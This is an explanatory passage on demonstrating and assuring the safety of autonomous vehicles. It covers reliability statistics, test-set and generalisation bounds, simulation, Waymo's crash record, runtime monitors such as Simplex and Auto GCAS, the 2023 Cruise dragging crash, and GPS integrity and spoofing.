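They also found limits in each of the other ways of gaining confidence. Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns, because the frequent faults show up first and leave the rarer ones. In one military-style command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Any repair can also introduce a new fault. Installing several independently written programs helps less than it would if their failures were independent, because different programmers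 tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the probability that it will succeed next time is only (n + 1)/(n + 2).

A system could still be that reliable. The telephone exchanges of the time reportedly met a target of three minutes' downtime a year. But the argument is that nobody can demonstrate such reliability until the system has been in use for a very long time.

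### Starting from what the builders already know

Assuming an observer with no prior opinions is convenient but unrealistic, since nobody would put a shuttle on the road without some reason to think it safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) takes those reasons into account using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors have to state only two things: how confident they are, before road testing, that the vehicle meets its design goal, and the lowest death rate that is physically credible, which is above zero because a tyre can burst however good the software is. Many probability distributions fit these two statements. The method uses the one that leads to the lowest final confidence, so that assessors cannot inflate the result by choosing a favourable distribution.

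In their main example, the goal is a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers, and the assessors are 90 per cent confident that the cars meet it. The least favourable distribution gives a 90 per cent chance that the cars only just meet the goal and a 10 per cent chance that they are very slightly deadlier than human drivers, the kind of shortfall that takes longest to expose. The starting odds are therefore 9 to 1. Each mile without a death shifts the odds a little towards safety, and 95 per cent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1:

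n = ln(19/9) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million miles.

That is a quarter of the RAND figure. But assessors who start with 10 per cent confidence need 476 million miles, well above it. The two methods agree when the starting confidence is about 50 per cent. The conservative method also requires more miles when there have been failures. After 43 deaths, supporting a claim that the fleet is 20 per cent safer than human drivers takes 79 billion miles, against about 5 billion in the RAND analysis.

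The mathematics assumes that the chance of a death is the same in every mile and that miles are independent of one another, which Zhao and colleagues present as an approximation. A bigger problem is justifying the starting confidence, which they suggest could come from simple, conventionally verified safety subsystems and from the record of similar systems. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, though, a record alone justifies 90 per cent confidence only after eight successes out of eight, and no company has built eight earlier fleets known to be a hundred times safer than human drivers. The reply is logically sound, but it mostly replaces a shortage of evidence from road driving with a shortage of evidence from before road driving begins.

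It is more useful for short predictions. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst-case probability that a system will complete a given period of future operation without failing. After 10,000 hours without a failure, even Littlewood and Strigini's observer can be 95 per cent confident that the next 500 will also be failure-free. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", which builds on this by having a company start with a small deployment and expand it as safe hours accumulate. For the shuttle, that could mean a month with an attendant on board, then a few quiet hours a day without one. Passengers in the early stages still face some risk, but there are few of them.

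### What a test set proves

Engineers usually judge the shuttle's pedestrian detector on a held-out test set, a collection of labelled images that it never saw in training. Hoeffding's inequality gives the precision of such a test. If the n images are independent random samples of what the shuttle will meet, the probability that the measured error rate is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For 10,000 images and 95 per cent confidence,

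ε = √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points.

A detector that gets 2 per cent of the test images wrong could have a true error rate from 0.6 to 3.4 per cent. Making that range ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many images.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate, so its bound is looser than necessary for a nearly perfect detector. If the detector makes no mistakes on 10,000 images, the reasoning behind the 275 million miles gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on its error rate. At that error rate and ten frames a second, the detector would still misread a frame from the shuttle's cameras every five or six minutes on average.

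Independent samples are also hard to obtain. Ten thousand consecutive frames cover 17 minutes of video, with the same weather and many of the same people, so they carry far less information than 10,000 separate scenes. Random samples provide little evidence about attacks, because attackers choose their inputs.

A per-image error rate is also a poor measure of accident risk, because one misread frame is usually harmless but ten in a row can make the shuttle hit a pedestrian. A detector that misses a woman behind a large umbrella will probably miss her in the next frame as well. Long runs of errors are therefore more likely than if errors were independent, in which case a detector with a 1 per cent error rate would almost never make ten in a row. Zheng and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's accuracy provide only limited evidence about the safety of the whole system.

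EASA, in its concept paper on machine learning, wants applicants to go beyond a test score. Its objective LM-04 concerns generalisation bounds. Such a bound limits, with a stated probability, the gap between a model's error rate in development and its error rate in operation. Objective LM-14 then requires applicants to check the bound on test data. The classical bound depends on the number of training images N, the permitted chance of being wrong δ, and the VC dimension d, which is the largest number of examples that models of the same design could label in every possible way:

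gap < √((d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N).

A flexible model has a large VC dimension d and could have memorised its training data, so the bound is looser. For a detector with a VC dimension of one million, trained on a million images, the bound allows a gap of 83 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Reducing the gap to 1.4 points would take about 60 billion images.

EASA acknowledges that bounds for large neural networks are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data. For now, it accepts bounds from the testing phase that do not depend on the model's complexity, if the applicant has a large separate test set. These bounds come from calculations like Hoeffding's. EASA also warns that engineers who revise the model after seeing its test results may need a new test set, because they could otherwise tune the model to the old one.

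In the concept paper, EASA expected refinements from MLEAP, a two-year research project by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The partners studied whether data represent real conditions, how to guarantee that models generalise, and how to make them robust. According to EASA's description of the final report, they assessed methods and tools on complex aviation cases and proposed a development pipeline, which EASA is using in its rulemaking and in its work with WG-114. A pipeline clarifies what evidence to collect, but it doesn't reduce the number of images needed for a tight bound.

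### Scenarios and rare events

Most miles in a road test are uneventful, so scenario-based testing concentrates on difficult situations. The shuttle's engineers might write a scenario in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and then vary her distance, her walking speed, the lighting and the road conditions. They can run thousands of versions in a simulator and repeat a few on a test track with a dummy.

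Scenario tests produce a pass rate. Converting it to an accident rate requires knowing how often each scenario occurs. If a pedestrian steps out dangerously close once in 10,000 km, and the shuttle hits the pedestrian in one such case out of 1,000, this scenario contributes one collision per 10 million km. The accident rate is the sum over all listed scenarios, so it leaves out collisions in any scenario that nobody thought of. The reversing lorry could have been one of these.

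Simulating ordinary traffic avoids the need for a list, but most simulated journeys are as uneventful as real ones. Importance sampling makes them more productive. Engineers deliberately make dangerous events too common in the simulator and then give each resulting collision less weight. Suppose that pedestrians step out late in one encounter out of 10,000, that one late step in 100 ends in a collision, and that nothing else does. The true rate is one collision per million encounters, so engineers would need about 100 million ordinary simulations to see 100 collisions. If they put a late step into half of the simulations, they need only 20,000. Late steps are now 5,000 times too common, so each collision counts as 1/5,000, and the estimate comes out right:

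100 × (1/5,000) / 20,000 = 1 in a million.

The method needs far fewer runs, but its estimate is only as accurate as the real-world frequency used to calculate it. If late steps happen once in 2,000 encounters, the true collision rate is five times the estimate. The method can also miss a type of collision that the engineers did not expect and so did not make more common in the simulation. Such a collision may not occur even once in 20,000 runs.

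### Whether to believe the simulator

Simulation makes it practical to test over so many miles that mileage is no longer the limit. But in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their original argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulated test environment is trustworthy and whether the program that decides if the system passed is correct. For example, a checking program that recorded only collisions in which the shuttle was moving would have passed the shuttle that stood still in front of the lorry.

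Engineers establish a simulator's credibility by comparing it with reality, one part at a time and then as a whole. They can compare simulated braking distances with those measured on dry and wet tarmac, and rebuild a photographed street in the simulator to see whether the detector finds the same people in both versions. Then they can run the same scenarios in the simulator and on a track, including some that they did not use to adjust the simulator, and compare how close the shuttle came to the dummy. They can also compare the predicted number of hard stops per 1,000 km with the number recorded in traffic.

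All these comparisons involve events common enough to observe. There are too few real shuttle collisions to compare with the simulated ones, so the simulator's accuracy on collisions has to be extrapolated. Importance sampling makes this problem worse because it concentrates on close calls, where small errors can change the outcome. An error of 30 cm in the simulated stopping distance matters little when the shuttle stops 3 metres short of a pedestrian, but the simulator may show a near miss when the real shuttle would have stopped 20 cm too late.

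*TeraSim* (2025) illustrates the difficulty of judging whether a simulated crash rate is realistic. This traffic simulator ran about 6,000 test episodes with the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, and produced a crash about every 240 miles, some 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The planner received perfect information about surrounding objects, so faulty perception did not cause the crashes. The cause could be bad planning or simulated drivers who behave worse than real ones. The result is good evidence that the simulator can find failures, but only a comparison with Autoware's record on real roads could show whether the crash rate is realistic.

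### Waymo's record on real roads

By far the largest body of operational evidence comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. The company counts about 183 crashes in which anyone was injured, inside or outside its car, regardless of fault. Human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance, so Waymo's figure is 82 per cent lower. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures are about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers, a reduction of 95 per cent.

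The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it by where its cars drive, since busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figures to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

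| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's injury crash rate varies little between cities, but the highest benchmark rate is more than three times the lowest. Waymo's cars have more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, yet their percentage reduction against the benchmark is much larger in San Francisco. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the benchmark's accuracy.

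Waymo calculates 95 per cent confidence intervals by standard methods for counts of rare events. With 183 crashes, chance gives a range of roughly 157 to 212, so the reduction lies between about 79 and 85 per cent. With only 3 serious crashes, the interval for the reduction is wider, from about 85 to 99 per cent. These intervals treat the benchmark as exact and leave out errors in the estimate of unreported crashes, for which Waymo says an interval is hard to compute.

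Independent researchers broadly agree with the result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, analysed federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 after removing duplicates and incidents too minor for a person to report. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. In that study, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the average human-driven car and 90 per cent fewer than recent models with modern driver assistance, so little of the advantage comes from Waymo's cars being newer. According to Waymo,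 the insurer Swiss Re carried out the claims study with the company.

IIHS mainly criticizes the data system, which it says "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Companies must report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for its competitors. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also have reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo explains that it has no mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers, so its analysis cannot show whether its cars are safer than a careful human.

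### Deaths, new cities and new software

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but they do not establish its fatality rate, because the 275 million figure assumes no deaths and an unchanging vehicle. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and its three or so serious crashes may include fatal ones. As indirect evidence, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are encouraging, but any doubts about the simulator also apply to them.

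Early crash figures from a new city can mislead in either direction. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 4 per cent more police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Austin, but the sample was too small to support any conclusion about the city. Waymo's later count there, over 21 million miles, shows 84 per cent fewer injury crashes, though this is a different measure from police-reportable crashes. Waymo's analysis provides no direct evidence about safety in snow or on freeways, because none of the company's cities has much snow and the analysis excludes freeways.

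Miles driven in one city or with one software version help support a reliability claim about another, but less than one might expect. Zhao and colleagues suppose that a fleet has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough for their 95 per cent claim. If the assessors are certain that a second city is no more dangerous, the claim carries over without any further driving. If they are 99 per cent sure, they need another 19 million miles there. If they are 80 per cent sure, they need 170 million, more than twice as many as in the first city, because their strong initial confidence applied only to the first city. The same calculation applies to a new software version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter and counts test miles as evidence of reliability only for the version that drove them.

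Waymo's analysis pools data from all its versions because splitting the miles would weaken the statistics. For each new release, the company relies on tests before deployment and on its safety case. With a large fleet, it can at least detect a serious deterioration quickly. Waymo's cars drove about half a million miles a day in the first half of 2026, so a new version installed on all of them would cover five million miles in ten days. Over that distance, there would be three or four injury crashes at Waymo's usual rate and about nineteen at the human rate, an obvious difference. If the new version only doubled Waymo's usual rate, there would be about seven, which could easily be due to chance.

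A town with one shuttle gets no such warning. If the shuttle drives 100 km a day and is as dangerous as the human drivers in Waymo's benchmark, it will have an injury crash about once every twelve years, and its builders will replace the software many times in that period.

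## Runtime assurance: monitors and safe fallback behaviour

Runtime assurance means monitoring a system in operation and switching to a simpler, trusted behaviour when a safety limit is near. The builders of a single shuttle cannot wait twelve years for crash statistics to reveal a dangerous software update, but they can add a second, simpler program that checks each command before it reaches the brakes and steering. Sifakis and Harel describe a trend towards runtime assurance. The older approach requires engineers to work out every cause of danger at the design stage, which Sifakis and Harel consider unrealistic for a machine in a complex environment.

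### The Simplex architecture

A common design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which *S3A* (2012) describes as "using simplicity to control complexity". Engineers have used it in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics. In the shuttle, the neural network and the planner would form the main controller, which performs well but which nobody has fully verified. The backup controller would only brake to a halt in its lane, so engineers could verify it. A monitor and a switch connect the two controllers to the vehicle, and ten times a second the system goes through these steps:

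1. The main controller proposes a command, such as holding the present speed.
2. The monitor calculates what state the shuttle would be in one cycle later.
3. If the backup could still keep the shuttle safe from that state, the switch passes the command on.
4. Otherwise the switch passes on the backup's command, and the shuttle brakes.

The design is sound provided that the backup can keep the system safe starting from any state in which the switch may fire. Engineers call such states recoverable. A vehicle can be unharmed but no longer in a recoverable state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour.

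If the condition holds, the proof is short. The shuttle starts in a recoverable state. In each cycle, either the main controller's command leads to another recoverable state, or the backup takes over and keeps the shuttle in one. The shuttle therefore never leaves the recoverable states, none of which is a collision. Engineers use the same induction with safety certificates, but here it requires no assumptions about the network, so it holds however badly the network behaves.

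### When the monitor has to act

Suppose the town extends the route along a faster road, where the shuttle travels at 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. All passengers now wear seat belts, so the shuttle can brake at 4 m/s². Half a second passes between a lidar measurement and the moment the brakes take hold. The shuttle then needs

10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 4) = 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 metres

to stop, and the monitor has to act before an obstacle is that close. In practice it needs a little more room, because it checks only ten times a second. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common remedy, which is to shrink the recoverable region by as much as the state can change in one time step. If the main controller is accelerating at 1 m/s², the shuttle will be a metre further on and slightly faster by the next check, so the monitor has to step in at about 18.8 metres.

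If the monitor brakes at a measured distance of 17.5 metres but the obstacle is e metres closer, the shuttle hits it at √(8e) metres per second. A half-metre error causes a collision at 2 m/s, and a 2-metre error causes one at 4 m/s, or about 14 km/h. Small errors matter this much because a braking vehicle loses most of its speed in the last few metres.

Engineers can add the largest expected error to the threshold, so with an error of up to 2 metres the monitor would act at 19.5 metres instead of 17.5. This causes more unnecessary braking, and no margin helps if the sensors miss an obstacle altogether.

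### Control barrier functions

A switch that applies either no brakes or full brakes makes for a rough ride, and near the threshold it can flip rapidly between the two controllers. A control barrier function allows gentler corrections. It is a function h of the vehicle's state x that is zero or positive throughout the safe set and negative outside it. The monitor accepts a command u only if

ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0,

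where ḣ is the rate at which h would change under that command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, h is zero and may not fall at all, so the vehicle cannot cross. From the commands that satisfy the inequality, the program picks the one closest to what the main controller requested.

For the shuttle, leaving out the half-second delay, h could be the distance to a stationary obstacle minus the braking distance, or d − v²/8. With α(h) = h, the inequality at 10 m/s limits the acceleration to

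u ≤ 0.4h − 4.

A shuttle travelling at 10 m/s may no longer accelerate once the obstacle is 22.5 metres away. If it is still at that speed at 17.5 metres, it must brake at 2 m/s² or more, and at 12.5 metres it must brake at the full 4 m/s². Full braking satisfies the inequality everywhere in the safe set, so the program always has an acceptable command.

Finding h is hard for systems with many state variables. A shuttle heading straight for a wall has only two, but for a complex vehicle engineers may find only a safe set much smaller than the true one, which makes the monitor intervene too often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that such precomputed checks need little computation at run time, but that their guarantees depend on the accuracy of the functions they use.

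The alternative is to simulate the backup on board. In each cycle, the monitor calculates the path the vehicle would follow if the backup took over, and checks that it ends somewhere safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that with such checks the backup does not need a proof of its own and can even be a neural network. The vehicle always keeps the last plan that passed the check, and follows it if the backup's next plan fails. In the paper's case study, this provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

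### Auto GCAS and the ASTM practice

The US Air Force has flown a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on the F-16 since 2014. Auto GCAS treats the pilot as the untrusted controller. Its one recovery manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. The system continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and starts the manoeuvre if that path, plus a buffer, would meet the terrain.

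In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The US Navy plans to fit the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week.

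The collision-avoidance system's developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system can't prevent collisions if pilots switch it off, and one pilot said that a single false activation would probably make them do so. In a 1995 study, test pilots dived at the ground from various angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers decided that the system should activate only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

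*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), published by the standards organisation ASTM as F3269, sets requirements for using this architecture in unmanned aircraft. It requires an input manager in addition to the monitor, the switch and one or more recovery functions. The input manager checks that incoming data are in range and consistent with one another before the monitor uses them. Designers must also account for every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery.

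They also have to work out the system's coverage, which is the set of conditions in which both a monitor and a recovery function work. If the shuttle's monitor works everywhere except in dense fog, and its emergency braking works everywhere except on ice, the coverage excludes both fog and ice. The practice allows the system to be used only within its coverage.

F3269 places the burden of proof on the monitor, switch and recovery function instead of the network. The worse the consequences of a network failure, the higher the assurance level these parts need. This lets developers update the network after certification with fewer changes to the approval. ASTM leaves designers to specify the acceptable rate of false alarms, and it warns them not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed main function.

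### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The guarantees hold only in the conditions that the engineers assumed, so the shuttle also has to detect when it leaves them. It can easily check parts of the operational design domain by comparing its position with the map and the time with sunset, and by measuring visibility. But a scene can meet every stated condition and still be unlike the training images, for example when someone crosses the road in a carnival costume on a sunny day. Engineers cannot write rules that cover all such scenes.

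One method uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress normal data and then rebuild it. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar data badly, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt version is a warning sign. Ranjbar and colleagues report results for two detectors of this type:

| Detector | What it monitors | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar anomaly detector | Driving data with artificial obstacle-like anomalies | 90.2% accuracy, against 85.1% for a leading earlier method |
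| INDRA | Messages inside the vehicle, for signs of intrusion | Over 80% detection for many attacks, under 1% false alarms |

These rates are not good enough to control the brakes directly. At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would stop the shuttle every ten seconds on average. Waiting for five alarms in a row would remove nearly all the false ones if they were independent, but it would delay braking by 0.4 seconds, or 4 metres of travel. The lidar result also depends on anomalies that researchers invented, and real ones may be harder to detect. Ranjbar and colleagues add that a powerful autoencoder may rebuild anomalies as if they were normal, so a more capable network can be a worse detector.

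This kind of detector is more useful for slower responses, such as reducing speed or alerting a remote operator. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception software report "unknown" when its assumptions fail or its uncertainty is too high. The shuttle's planner could then treat an unknown object as a pedestrian until better data arrive.

### Whether a verified monitor can excuse an unverified network

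The main attraction of runtime assurance is the argument that a verified monitor makes an unverified network acceptable. The vehicle stays safe whatever the network does, provided that the monitor, switch and backup all work as specified, the monitor has accurate information and acts in time, and the fallback is safe wherever it begins. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the verification gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it each time that controller changes. This would spare the shuttle's builders much of the work of gathering new evidence for every software version.

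The argument is valid, but its premises are hard to satisfy. If the monitor gets its list of obstacles from the same network as the planner, neither will account for a pedestrian the network misses. The monitor needs its own source of information, such as a simple check of the lidar data for anything solid ahead. That check cannot distinguish a child from an empty cardboard box, so the shuttle will sometimes stop for boxes. Faults and attacks can also corrupt the lidar data.

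The monitor has to run in every cycle to act in time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller, and that an operating-system fault can crash the monitor or the backup. *S3A* describes a version that moves the monitor and the backup to a separate chip.

A faster chip would not help with a pedestrian who steps out 12 metres ahead, because she is already inside the 17.5-metre limit when she appears. The shuttle could stop for her only if it were already travelling at 8 m/s or less. If she could step out 3 metres ahead, the limit would be 3.3 m/s, or 12 km/h. A monitor that allowed for this would hold the shuttle to that speed whenever it passed someone on the pavement. Engineers therefore have to assume that people on the pavement will usually stay there, and the guarantee does not cover those who step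 off without warning.

The network's quality still matters as long as the safeguard can fail. Hobbs and colleagues give the reliability of Auto GCAS as 98 per cent. Suppose the shuttle's network makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 hours and the safeguard catches 98 per cent of these mistakes. One mistake then gets through every 5,000 hours, or in less than a year and a half at ten hours a day. The true figure could be worse, because heavy rain that causes the network to make a mistake may also cause the monitor to miss it. With a pilot, who hardly ever flies at the ground, a safeguard of the same reliability lets far fewer mistakes through. Hobbs and colleagues therefore present runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety, and still expect some confidence in the main controller.

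### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Auto GCAS has an unusually good fallback because the sky above a diving aircraft is nearly always empty. A road vehicle usually has to stop, and the industry calls the resulting state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) objects in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only a stable, stopped condition, whose risk need not be minimal.

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructs the crash from an investigation that Cruise commissioned:

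| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
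| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a mode that gradually stops the car |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, with her still underneath |

The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Its collision detector had wrongly registered a side impact, so the software carried out a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer. If the wheel had not slipped against her body, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The investigators identified no hardware or software failure. As in Tempe, the system was not designed to handle what happened, in this case a person under the car.

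The crash also supports giving a monitor a simple obstacle check that does not depend on classification, provided that the check triggers braking soon enough. When the software commanded braking, it was no longer reliably tracking the woman as a pedestrian, and the car braked because it detected occupied space ahead. The command came half a second after she entered the lane, and braking when she entered would have avoided the impact entirely.

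*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that the pedestrian survived her severe injuries, and argues that waiting for remote confirmation before moving could have prevented the dragging. Cruise had reason to clear the road quickly, since the city had criticised its stranded cars for blocking traffic and emergency crews. But remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, so waiting for them would have caused little delay. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and its vehicle regulator said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month.

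The obvious remedy for the shuttle is a latched fallback, which stays in control until a separate release condition is met. After any suspected contact, the shuttle would hold its brakes until a person had checked around and beneath it. But the shuttle also stayed put in front of the reversing lorry, when backing away would have been safer. To choose correctly in both cases, a fallback would have to determine whether anyone was under the wheels. In San Francisco, a side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify them.

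## Integrity of measurements: when a system can trust its sensors

Even if a runtime monitor calculates the shuttle's stopping distance without error, it can brake too late if the measurements it uses are wrong. Engineers use the term "integrity" when discussing whether a measurement can be trusted, but each of three professions uses it in a different sense.

| Sense | Field | Requirement | Example of failure in the shuttle |
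|---|---|---|---|
| Data integrity | Computer security | Nobody has altered the data on the way | Someone edits the lidar's messages on the internal network |
| Signal integrity | Navigation | The measurement is correct to within a stated limit, or a warning comes in time | The satellite position is 60 metres off and no alarm sounds |
| Safety integrity | Functional safety | A safety function is as dependable as its grade demands | The emergency brake fails more often than its grade allows |

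IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 fewer than one per 100 million hours. The ASIL grades for cars adapt this scheme.

A system can have data integrity without signal integrity. If a passing lorry knocks the shuttle's lidar two degrees out of line, every message still arrives unaltered, so data integrity is intact. But an object 30 metres ahead appears about a metre to one side of its true position. Unless something detects the shift, the system has lost signal integrity, and even a SIL 4 brake would act on the wrong position.

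People confuse signal integrity with accuracy, which is the typical size of the error. A receiver has excellent accuracy but poor integrity if it is right to within a metre for 99.9 per cent of the day and 50 metres off, without warning, for the remaining 86 seconds. A cruder receiver that is often 20 metres off, but always reports that its error may be that large, has better integrity. Authenticity means that the signal comes from its supposed source, but an authentic satellite signal can still mislead if it bounces off a building before it reaches the antenna.

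Availability is the share of time that a service works. Jamming, which drowns out satellite signals with radio noise, removes availability but leaves integrity intact if the receiver reports the loss. In general, a warning helps only those who have another way to navigate. On 14 May 2026, a medical plane crashed into a mountainside in New Mexico, killing four people, while the military was jamming GPS in the area. Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, reports that pilots had received warnings of the jamming. Experts said the crew should have been able to land by ground-based navigation or by sight. Investigators have not yet determined the cause of the crash.

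### Alert limits and protection levels

Aviation has worked out signal integrity in the most detail, because a pilot descending through cloud cannot compare the satellite position with the view. The scheme uses four quantities:

- The alert limit is the largest position error with which the operation is still safe.
- The protection level is a bound that the receiver calculates for its own error.
- The time to alert is the longest acceptable delay between a dangerous error and the warning.
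- The integrity risk is the highest acceptable probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and no warning comes in time.

The receiver cannot measure its true error, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. If the protection level is lower, the approach may continue. Otherwise the receiver warns the crew.

LPV-200 is a satellite-guided approach that can bring an aircraft down to 200 feet before the pilot has to see the runway. Its published limits are:

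| Quantity | LPV-200 |
|---|---|
| Horizontal alert limit | 40 m |
| Vertical alert limit | 35 m |
| Time to alert | 6 seconds |
| Integrity risk | 2 in 10 million per approach |

A protection level below the limit is not always enough. *ARAIM TSG Reference ADD v3.1*, a design document for a newer method of monitoring satellites from on board, also requires the vertical error to stay within 4 metres 95 per cent of the time and within 10 metres 99.99999 per cent of the time. Faults too small to detect reliably may push the error past 15 metres no more than 0.001 per cent of the time.

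In simplified form, the protection level is

PL = K × σ,

where σ is the expected standard deviation of the position error and K depends on how rarely the error may exceed the bound. If errors follow a normal distribution and the bound may fail once in 10 million times, K is 5.33. With σ at 3.75 metres, the protection level is 20 metres. GPS World notes that users outside aviation can do the same calculation, although its assumptions make it very conservative.

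### A 60-metre error behind a 20-metre bound

Suppose the shuttle uses its satellite position to look up the speed limit, and its builders adopt aviation's 40-metre alert limit. Someone broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals, an attack called spoofing, and moves the calculated position 60 metres forward. The shuttle is approaching a school, where the limit is 10 km/h, but its calculated position is already past the school, so it accelerates to 25 km/h and drives past the school gate. No alarm sounds because the protection level stays at 20 metres, below the alert limit.

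The receiver has calculated the bound correctly, but σ depends on the satellites' positions in the sky and the usual noise in their signals, and the counterfeit signals imitate both. A bound that is very conservative about ordinary errors can therefore be useless against an attacker.

Receivers also check whether the measurements agree with one another. A position fix has four unknowns (three coordinates and the receiver's clock error), so eight satellites supply four more measurements than necessary. If one satellite's clock fails and its measured distance is wrong by 100 metres, that distance conflicts with the other seven and the receiver can discard it. Designers concentrate on one or two faults at a time because three or more independent faults almost never occur together.

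A spoofer replaces all eight signals at once and computes them for a single false position. The measured distances y depend on the position and clock error x roughly as

y = Hx + noise,

where H describes the directions to the satellites. The spoofer supplies H(x + c) + noise instead, with c as the desired shift. The receiver then finds x + c, and the eight distances fit that answer as well as genuine ones would fit the truth. This works for a shift of any size. Agreement among satellites is good evidence only if their errors have separate causes.

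### Spoofing in 2025 and 2026

Spoofing has become common around conflict zones. According to IATA, the airlines' trade association, reports of spoofing in 2025 were 193 per cent above the 2023 level, and reports of jamming were up 67 per cent (AviationPros, *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*). RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) reports that EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. It also quotes a belief that the true number is 50 times higher, which would be 300,000 a year, or about 800 a day. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), a group of aviation specialists, estimated that spoofing affected 1,500 flights a day in the summer of 2024. The two daily figures cover different years and perhaps different regions, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

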